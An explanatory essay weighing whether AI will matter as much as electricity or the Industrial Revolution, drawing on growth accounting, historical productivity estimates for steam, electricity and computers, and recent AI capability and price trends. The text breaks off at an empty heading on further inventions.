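# Is AI as important as electricity or the Industrial Revolution? The case for and against

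## What does it mean to compare AI with electricity or the Industrial Revolution?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do with their minds, such as reading, writing, planning and programming. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models available at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out long pieces of work with little supervision. Executives and economists often explain how much AI matters by comparing it with steam power, electricity or the Industrial Revolution, the shift to mechanised production that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. The comparison is a forecast that AI will eventually change how most people work and how rich they are. If the forecast is wrong, AI may still be a useful and profitable technology, like many others.

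The best-known version of the comparison comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng gave a talk at Stanford on 25 January 2017, which Synced's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) summarised. insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) quotes him as saying "AI is the new electricity" and then listing industries that electricity had transformed: agriculture, transport, communication and manufacturing. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further at Davos on 24 January 2018, calling AI "more profound than electricity or fire" (World Economic Forum, *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google*, 2018). He repeated the remark on American television in April 2023, giving as his reason that AI "gets to the essence of what intelligence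 is" (Fortune, 2023). The most ambitious version in current use comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis said AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster.

These remarks make quite different claims, though they sound alike. Ng was talking about how broadly AI would apply, and he was fairly modest about the technology itself, calling it "still extremely limited" compared with human intelligence (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Andrew Ng*, 2017). Pichai's reason has little to do with economics. Hassabis estimated how large the change would be and how fast it would come.

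### Three claims inside one comparison

Most of the argument about AI and electricity concerns one of these claims, and people often defend one with evidence for another:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. AI will have roughly as large an effect as electricity had.
3. AI will change the growth regime, meaning the long-run pace of economic growth and the process that sustains it, as the Industrial Revolution did.

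A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with a better bread oven: the oven makes bakers more effective, while steam raised productivity in one industry after another. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the concept in 1995, and Trajtenberg (2017), in *AI as the next GPT*, applied it to AI. (The abbreviation in that title stands for general-purpose technology and has nothing to do with OpenAI's models of the same name.)

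Calling a technology "general-purpose" implies little about how much it matters. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 general-purpose technologies in history, ranging from the wheel and writing to lean production, a way of running factories with very little stock. So someone can accept that AI is a general-purpose technology and still expect it to matter much less than electricity did.

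Matching electricity is a much stronger claim, but it is weaker than it first appears, because electricity did not visibly speed up growth. It changed factories, homes and communication, and modern life would collapse without it. Yet income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), lists the technologies that arrived during that time: electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. All of them raised living standards enormously, but the growth rate stayed roughly constant. AI could be as important as electricity and leave the growth rate unchanged too.

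*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) ranks the Industrial Revolution and the invention of farming one level above electricity and the internal combustion engine. The two levels are similar in breadth, since electricity also reached almost every part of life. They differ in what the paper calls extremity, the size of the change relative to its period. Only farming and the Industrial Revolution clearly altered the long-run course of measures such as health, income and energy use. The paper cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who describes the Industrial Revolution as a "phase transition", after which the economy no longer followed its old rules and growth began to sustain itself.

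Electricity is also a single technology, whereas the Industrial Revolution was a cluster of inventions and institutions that took shape over several generations, from roughly the middle of the eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any one technology, even steam, brought about a change of that size alone. Crawford (2022) criticises histories centred on steam and coal as too narrow for the same reason. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the period was "the invention of a new method of invention", meaning a better way of producing new technology in general. On this account, rapid short-run productivity growth was not the main feature of the Industrial Revolution, so a person could believe that AI resembles it and still expect several decades of unremarkable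 productivity growth.

The term "industrial revolution" adds to the confusion because historians commonly count several. In Kishtainy's numbering, steam defines the first, electricity the second and information technology the third. A headline that calls AI "a new industrial revolution" may mean only that AI belongs in this series, alongside electricity and computers. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) distinguishes between two terms, arguing that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology and might also prove to be a "revolutionary technology", a class reserved for changes like the coming of agriculture and industry.

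The comparison also depends on whether AI is treated as part of a larger technology or as a group of technologies. For Perez (2024), AI is a development within the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s. If so, electricity should be compared with computing as a whole, and AI with something smaller, perhaps the electric motor. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest instead that AI may be less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning, which would make the Industrial Revolution a closer match. Neither choice is wrong, but each greatly affects the answer before anyone looks at the evidence.

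### The economic terms, with a small example

Economists usually judge technologies by their effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year, and on labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Labour productivity can rise because workers have more equipment or because they produce more with the same equipment. Economists measure the second effect with total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and use it as a measure of technical progress. Because they calculate it as a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management and measurement errors.

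Growth accounting splits economic growth into the contributions of labour, capital and technology. In the simplest version:

growth of labour productivity = growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked)

If output per hour rises by 2% in a year, capital per hour rises by 2.4%, and a third of national income goes to the owners of capital, then the additional capital accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the output growth, and total factor productivity accounts for the other 1.2. Economic historians apply the same arithmetic to single technologies, such as steam engines, by adding the contribution of investment in the technology to the efficiency gains in the industries that made or used it. The method is worse at measuring the effect of inventions that a technology prompts elsewhere, which is a problem because such inventions are part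 of what defines a general-purpose technology.

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows. If AI makes every office 10% more productive and then produces no further gains, that is a level effect, even though growth will look faster while offices are adopting it. During that period, the statistics can look identical to those of a growth effect.

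If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth that would otherwise be 2%, an income of $100 becomes $210 after 30 years instead of $181. The gap is 16%, or almost two extra months' income every year. If the extra growth then stops, the country returns to growing at 2% but stays 16% richer than it would have been, which is a large level effect. If the extra half point continues for a century, the gap reaches 63%.

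The table compares those rates with two extremes. The bottom row uses the threshold for "explosive growth" from Davidson (2021). *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* defines the term as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, while the other rows are best read as growth in income per person.

| Annual growth | Time to double | $100 after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (a nearly stagnant economy) | about 690 years | $103 |
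| 2% (the United States since the 1870s) | 35 years | $181 |
| 2.5% (the same, plus half a point) | 28 years | $210 |
| 30% (the threshold for explosive growth) | 2.6 years | about $262,000 |

Going from the first row to the second is an example of what people mean by a change of growth regime. Going from the second to the third would be a great success for economic policy, but people wouldn't call it a change of regime. Whether another such change is plausible depends partly on how much history one looks at. Growth in the richest economies has been constant for 150 years, as Davidson notes, but over 10,000 years the growth of world output has accelerated greatly.

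The steady 2% growth rate can also hide a technology's effect. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, used growth accounting to show that American growth since the 1950s has come partly from rising education and a rising share of investment going into new ideas, neither of which can rise forever. If those sources fade, a technology could have a large effect just by keeping growth at 2%, and the growth rate would look unchanged. Electricity may have had this effect. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones treats keeping growth at 2% as roughly the least to expect from AI as the latest general-purpose technology, then sets out the case that automating intelligence itself could have broader effects than electricity did.

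### The Technological Richter Scale

One way to compare technologies without economics is the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. It ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. As on the earthquake scale, each level is about ten times as powerful as the one below it and about ten times as rare. The lower levels run from a passing thought in the shower up to the video recorder, a high 6. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definitions at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the scale in its surveys. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts give level 8 the highest probability for AI by 2040.

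| Level | Technology of the... | Silver's examples | The institute's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | decade | credit cards, social media | credit cards |
| 8 | century | electricity, automobiles, the internet | electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | millennium | fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | agriculture, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | epoch | AI taking over humanity's dominant position | the rise of humans |

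The scale does show how far apart the popular comparisons are. Electricity is an 8, and the Industrial Revolution is a 9 in the Forecasting Research Institute's version. Taken literally, the scale puts a factor of ten between them, so they aren't interchangeable. Pichai's "electricity or fire" also pairs an 8 with a 9. Hassabis's "ten times the Industrial Revolution" would be a 10, the same level as the appearance of human beings.

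Seismologists can measure the energy an earthquake releases, but Silver's scale has no such unit, so it is unclear what increases tenfold from one level to the next. Rarity is easier to judge than power, so in practice people rank a technology by how many others of similar importance they can remember. Opinions differ even near the bottom. Silver puts blockchain, the record-keeping system behind cryptocurrencies, among the 7s, while Mowshowitz, after polling readers, moves it to a low 6 at best. Silver's 9s are all inventions or practices, but the institute adds a whole historical period, which again means comparing one technology with a cluster. The 9s also mix the past effects of the wheel with the possible effects of nuclear weapons, judged by expected value.

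How important a technology seems also depends on when it is judged. The San Francisco Fed (2026) counts nearly 100 years between the first generation of electric current in the 1830s and the point at which electricity lifted productivity growth, so a panel ranking electricity in 1870 would have had little reason to choose 8. Speed is also separate from size, and Hassabis blurs the two when he multiplies ten times the size by ten times the speed to get "a hundred X". Ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year, but only ten times as much in total.

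### What GDP leaves out

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr use GDP per person to approximate living standards, and there is no better single number for comparisons across 150 years. But GDP includes the price of a course of antibiotics and not the value of the life they save, so it can greatly understate the importance of a cheap cure. Because it is an average, GDP per person also doesn't show who gains. According to work by the economic historian Robert Allen that Kishtainy describes, output per worker rose in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and wages caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Two generations of British workers therefore gained little from the growth in output.

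National output captures almost nothing of a technology's effect on political and military power. Nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers but barely affected output. For such cases, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose a non-economic test: whether a change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. They think AI-driven surveillance could pass this test by permanently shifting power from citizens to states, using capabilities that already existed when they wrote. That would make AI historically important even if its economic effect turned out to be small.

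Cultural effects are even harder to measure. The printing press is at level 9 mainly because of its effects on religion, science and literacy, which fifteenth-century national accounts would not have captured. Pichai's remark about the essence of intelligence is a similar kind of claim, which may be true but which productivity figures could neither confirm nor refute. Claims that AI will match electricity's economic effect, or change the rate of growth, are easier to test because we have records of how electricity and steam affected output and how long they took to do so.

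## How much did steam, electricity and computers change the economy, and how quickly?

Growth during the British Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that GDP per person grew by 0.13% a year in England between 1086 and 1700, then by 0.48% a year in Great Britain until 1870. At those rates, income per person slightly more than doubled over the first six centuries and slightly more than doubled again over the next 170 years. The later rate was much faster, but it was only about a quarter of the 2% a year that the United States has averaged since 1870.

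The acceleration was also gradual. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) reports that British labour productivity grew by 0.2% a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.3% from 1800 to 1830 and 1.1% from 1830 to 1860. Total factor productivity is now estimated to have grown by 0.37% a year in 1800–1830. Older estimates put the figure at 1.45%, which seemed to support historians who once described a much more sudden "take-off". Those estimates gave the cotton industry far too much weight and used an unsuitable price index to correct for inflation. Cotton grew extraordinarily fast, but it started small, and new machinery hardly affected large occupations such as domestic service.

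Researchers still disagree about when growth began. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, infer productivity from wages and population. Between 1300 and 1450 plague halved the English population, and real wages rose because each surviving worker had more land. As the population recovered, wages fell again, and by 1630 both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Had productivity improved in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. The paper concludes that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. (Those are rates per decade, so even the last is only about half a per cent a year.)

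In Broadberry's figures, income per person grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than it had after the Black Death or in the late seventeenth century. The same link between population and income explains why. The earlier growth came while the population was falling, which left more land and equipment for each person and couldn't continue indefinitely. In the nineteenth century, incomes rose while the population grew rapidly, and years of falling income became rarer and milder. The pattern of growth had changed, but someone studying annual growth rates in 1830 would have seen little sign of it. The fastest growth came more than a century later, between 1950 and 1974, when British output per hour rose by 3.3% a year.

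### Steam

Steam is the technology people most often associate with the Industrial Revolution. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to British labour productivity growth. The table gives his results in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
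|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its effect peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, and two-thirds of the peak came from railways. Even in the middle of the century, steam accounted for only about a quarter of productivity growth. Crafts and Woltjer's estimate for the years before 1830 is just as small as the earlier one, but their figure for 1870–1910 is higher, at 0.31 points, so it is unclear how much the effect faded after the peak.

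The early figures are so low mainly because growth accounting weights the growth of equipment by its share of national income. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year in 1800–1830, but income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income, so the contribution was 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points a year. Between 1870 and 1910 horsepower per worker again grew by 3.9% a year, but the engines' share had risen to 2.2%, so they contributed about 0.09 points. A technology can spread quickly for decades and barely affect national growth because it is still a small part of the economy.

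Steam power spread slowly because it was expensive. Water power remained good value for many purposes, and steam only caught up with it in 1830, when each supplied about 160,000 horsepower. The annual cost of one steam horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines burned much less but needed better boilers, and textile mills couldn't run them profitably until the 1840s. For the same power, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century used a sixth of the coal that pre-Watt engines needed, and the best engines of the early twentieth century used a fifteenth. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services used practically none.

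Crafts's figures leave out productivity gains that steam may have caused in other industries, which economists call spillovers. He argues that these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had originally developed the main advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial cities. After 1850 the spillovers were probably larger, because better engines encouraged bigger factories and steamships made foreign trade cheaper. Including them would raise steam's total effect but place even more of it after 1850.

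Bouscasse and colleagues suggest a different reason to think steam mattered more than 0.02 points a year. With coal-fired steam power, producing energy no longer took up much land. They attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land in production, which standard growth accounting doesn't capture because it holds land's share fixed. I think this is consistent with the slow start, because Britain had too little steam power before 1830 for it to have changed much by then.

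### Electricity in factories

Electricity took about 40 years to have a large effect on productivity, half as long as steam did. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what American factories did during that time.

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove all the machines. It turned long metal "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, whether or not that suited the work. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

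Manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the existing shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The change was worthwhile if a river some miles away could supply cheap power, but it didn't improve the way the factory worked.

In the 1890s some firms switched to "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A department could now start and stop on its own, and architects could add wings to a factory without working out how to run a shaft into them. Coal consumption typically fell by 20 to 25%, but this saved very little money because fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product.

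The larger gains came from "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine and did away with the shafts. It usually cost more to install than group drive and often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its machine's maximum load, while a group motor had to handle only the group's average. But managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. With no belts overhead, they could install better lighting and travelling cranes for heavy parts. Operators could also control machine speeds more precisely. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as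 much power.

Unit drive eventually changed the buildings too. Walls and roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could build lighter, single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how this layout made the flow of materials faster and more reliable. It also suited Henry Ford's assembly methods, which spread widely in the same decade. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

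The economist Paul David made this delay famous in 1990 by comparing the dynamo, an early electric generator, with the computer. *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT* quotes his main explanation, "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". A steam-driven factory that still worked was often worth keeping, even if a new electric one would have been better. Another obstacle was that toolmakers had designed machines for belts and pulleys. Devine thinks machines designed for their own motors weren't common until after the First World War. Cheap electricity also arrived late. In 1909 factories still generated the power for most of their motors themselves. Larger power stations and long-distance transmission made purchased electricity the main source by 1919.

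David and Wright find that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than unrelated breakthroughs in a few industries. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital.

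Electricity wasn't the only change, however. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than they had been a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that firms responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, and that this reinforced the gains from reorganising factories around electric motors. Access to the technology was not enough to produce an American-style boom. British manufacturers could buy electric motors too, but Crafts and Woltjer report that total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year in 1924–1937, half the American rate of 3.8% in 1919–1941.

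Electricity's contribution to the American boom is hard to measure. Crafts and Woltjer's basic estimate is that it added 0.14 percentage points a year to productivity growth across the whole economy in the 1920s and 0.20 in 1929–1941. Including spillovers from redesigned factories raises the 1920s figure to 0.37. They estimate these spillovers by checking whether productivity accelerated more in industries that added more electric motors. Economists have no agreed method for measuring spillovers, so the higher figure is only a rough guide. But even 0.37 points is only about a sixth of the 2.4% annual growth in American output per hour in the 1920s.

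### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His observation became known as the Solow paradox, and it remained true for several years. American labour productivity grew by 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, more than two percentage points slower than in 1950–1972, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

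David describes three explanations that economists gave. One was that official statistics did not capture the gains, and another was that enthusiasts had oversold computers. David preferred the third, that the gains would be large but would arrive only after firms had changed their equipment, skills and organisation, as they had with electricity. He warned that this would probably take decades and that productivity might suffer in the meantime, as firms experimented and old assets lost their value.

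Crafts and Woltjer think there was never much of a paradox. They estimate that information and communications technology (computers, software and telecommunications equipment) added 0.77 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–1995, twice what steam added at its peak. Similarly, in figures that Crafts takes from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, the technology accounted for 0.68 points of total growth of 1.36% in 1974–1990, or half. On these estimates, computers were already having a large effect when Solow made his remark, and overall growth was low because the rest of the economy was doing badly.

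The size of the contribution depends on how one measures it. Sichel, whom David cites, earlier estimated that the use of computer hardware and software added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth in 1987–1993. That estimate excluded telecommunications equipment and efficiency gains at the firms that made computers. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which no one can do as well for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds nearly 0.2 points to the modern figure. Without it, computers would still be well ahead of steam, mainly because their prices fell by around 20% a year, far faster than those of steam engines or electric motors.

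The gains grew in the mid-1990s, as David had hoped. Crafts and Woltjer put the technology's contribution at 1.50 points a year in 1995–2004. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, puts growth in output per hour at roughly 3% a year during this boom, which he calls America's only burst of productivity growth since the 1970s. The boom didn't last, and in 2004–2012 the technology's contribution fell back to 0.64 points a year.

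The analogy between computers and electricity worked least well for how long the boom lasted. The surge of the 1920s began about half a century of fast productivity growth, whereas the computer boom was over in about ten years. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* that people looking to history for guidance about AI should give this disappointment as much weight as electrification. I take electrification as evidence that a slow start doesn't rule out a long boom, but a boom can also be short when it comes, as it was with computers.

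### Could the economy have managed without railways?

Growth accounting measures what a technology contributed to growth. As Crafts points out, this is different from how much poorer a country would have been without the technology, because people would have invested in something else instead.

In his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Robert Fogel estimated the "social saving" from American railways, meaning how much more it would have cost to move the same goods by the best alternative, such as canals, rivers and wagons. He concluded that without railways, the American economy of 1890 would have been less than 5% smaller. The economy was growing by nearly 4% a year at the time, so the loss would have been little more than a year's growth.

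Crafts uses the same method to measure improvements in the steam engine. One steam horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, in 1900 prices, a saving of £3.90. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the total saving was about £38 million a year, or 1.8% of GDP.

Fogel's result suggests that a technology can be widely used without being indispensable. Railways dominated American transport in 1890, but waterways could have carried much of the same traffic at a somewhat higher cost. A technology's economic importance depends on how much better it is than the next best option, which people rarely think about once they have stopped using it.

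The method estimates what it would have cost to carry the same goods without railways, so it misses the factories and cities that grew only because transport was cheap. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg have since estimated much larger gains from American railways by including the expansion of manufacturers that had been using too little labour and capital. Electricity also has a stronger claim to be indispensable than railways do. Steam could drive a loom and gas could light a street, but only electricity could have run a telephone exchange or a computer, so some of the growth that economists credit to computers also depended on electricity.

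### Were the great inventions a one-off?

The economist Robert Gordon gives great inventions a much larger role than Fogel gave the railways. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed life in ways no later century can repeat. Crafts and Woltjer list the four groups of technologies Gordon emphasises: electricity; the internal combustion engine and what followed from it, such as motorways and supermarkets; chemicals and other ways of "rearranging molecules"; and entertainment, communication and information.

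Gordon argues that many of these changes could happen only once. After a house gets running water, or travel speeds up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, further improvements will be smaller. Kishtainy describes this as the exhaustion of "low-hanging fruit". The productivity record fits the argument quite well. American total factor productivity grew by 0.9% a year in 1899–1909, 2.2% in 1960–1973 and 0.5% in 1973–1989. The computer boom was short, which also fits the argument.

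However, the great inventions explain only part of the growth in the good years. According to Crafts and Woltjer, the industries that embodied Gordon's four groups produced 38% of American total factor productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution was much more concentrated, with a few modernised industries producing 65% of it. Krugman notes that radical new technologies didn't drive the boom after the Second World War. Growth could therefore continue despite a shortage of great inventions if it can come from many ordinary improvements.

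Gordon could fairly respond that the ordinary improvements often depended on the great inventions. A shop that adopts better refrigeration and receives its stock by lorry counts as part of the rest of the economy, although it relies on electricity and the internal combustion engine. The postwar boom may also have been a late effect of both. I think this defends his account of the past reasonably well, but it doesn't by itself justify his pessimism about the future. Running water can arrive only once, but that doesn't rule out an equally important invention later. People in 1870 could have made the same argument about steam, before electricity and the internal combustion engine came into wide use.

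### The three technologies compared

The delay before a technology affects growth depends on when one starts counting. The final table counts from Watt's patent in 1769, Thomas Edison's first sales of electric power in 1882 and the microchip in 1959. All three could start earlier. Mines used steam engines before Watt, and counting from the first electric generators in the 1830s would add about 50 years to electricity's delay. An effect counts as measurable here if it adds at least 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The table gives ranges because Crafts, both alone and with Woltjer, averages estimates over long periods.

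By this measure, computers took almost as long as electricity to affect the economy, although their effect was several times larger. This weakens the common view that each new technology affects the economy faster than the last.

Yearly peaks also don't show how long the gains lasted. Compounded, Crafts and Woltjer's estimates imply that steam raised British labour productivity by about 28% between 1830 and 1910. For the United States, they imply a gain of about 42% from computers and communications between 1974 and 2012, but only about 8% from electricity between 1899 and 1941, even with spillovers in the 1920s. The figure for electricity seems far too low for a technology that people rank among the most important of its century. This is partly because output statistics are poor at valuing things like electric light at home, and because the estimates stop in 1941. But it also means that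 AI could match electricity's measured effect with a fairly small productivity gain. Adding 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade would exceed electricity's best decade but fall far short of what computers added between 1995 and 2004.

| Technology | Starting date | Years to a measurable effect | Years to the peak | Peak contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
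| Steam, including railways (Britain) | 1769 | 60–80 | 80–100 | 0.38 |
| Railways alone (Britain) | 1830 | 0–20 | 20–40 | 0.26 |
| Electricity (United States) | 1882 | 17–37 | 47–59, or 37–47 with spillovers | 0.20, or 0.37 with spillovers |
| Computers and communications (United States) | 1959 | 15–36 | 36–45 | 1.50 |

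## Does AI pass the tests for a general-purpose technology?

Most inventions have only a level effect, meaning that they speed up growth while firms are adopting them, and then the growth rate drops back. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) contrast these with two kinds of invention whose effects last much longer. In the title of an earlier version, they asked whether generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code, including today's frontier models) was a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb stands for inventions whose effect on growth fades once everyone has one, the dynamo for general-purpose technologies, and the microscope for methods of invention, which raise productivity by making research more effective.

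Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's concept has three tests that distinguish a general-purpose technology, such as the dynamo, from a narrower invention, such as the light bulb. The technology must be widely used, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Improvement and further invention make its effect last, because a better or cheaper version is worth using for new things, and those new uses give its makers a reason to improve it again.

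### Broad use

AI could be useful in most of the economy, because almost every office job involves reading, writing or analysis. Actual use is much more uneven. American surveys put the share of firms using AI anywhere from 17% to 88%, depending largely on how many small firms they include. Baily and colleagues report that 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills in May 2026, compared with 7% across all sectors. They also cite data from the AI company Anthropic on the use of its model, Claude, which show that programmers and scientists accounted for a far larger share of use than of jobs. Occupations covering about 88% of employment had a share of use no higher than their share of jobs.

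Such uneven use doesn't disqualify AI. Mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of Britain's steam power in 1870, a century after Watt's patent, yet steam is counted as a general-purpose technology. But the uneven use does mean that AI passes this test mainly on its potential and only partly on how firms have used it so far.

### Continued improvement

The evidence is much stronger here. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The units are arbitrary, because Epoch sets the scale by fixing one model from 2024 at 130 and one from 2025 at 150. The table lists some of the models that set a record when they came out.

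| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 174 |

Progress sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. Epoch fitted a trend line to data from before September 2026, and it implied a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that this single data point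 is weak evidence of a further acceleration.

The index measures performance on tests. A 14-point rise isn't a 14% rise in anything, and nobody knows how to convert the points into productivity. High scores also don't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

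Prices are easier to interpret. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of standard tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. A result that cost $100 would therefore cost $10 to $20 a year later. The paper calculates the cost of running each model by multiplying the amount of text it processed by the price its cheapest provider charged. The cost of steam power in a Lancashire mill took from 1830 to 1910 to fall by a factor of five. Computer prices fell by around 20% a year during their boom, compared with 80 to 90% a year for AI.

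Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary a lot with the method. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues get lower figures partly because they account for newer models writing much more text to answer the same question. Even within their data, the price of achieving the best scores on one science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the worst fell only 1.7-fold.

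The comparison with steam also makes AI look better than it should. A mill owner in 1910 wanted the same horsepower as one in 1830, but many AI users switch to the newest model instead of paying less for last year's. The cost of running the newest models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a similar split in the price of tokens, the short pieces of text that providers charge for. Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, but flagship models showed no clear downward trend. One exception is the record-setting model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which is listed at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than its predecessor.

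The distinction matters because productivity rises only when people get more for the same cost. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the progress with higher spending per question. They attribute a roughly threefold annual fall in the price of a given score to better algorithms, and the rest of the fall in price to cheaper chips and stronger competition. A threefold gain each year is still very fast by the standards of earlier technologies. But some of the rise in the index comes from developers and users spending more, and that part would slow if investment slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

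### Further inventions

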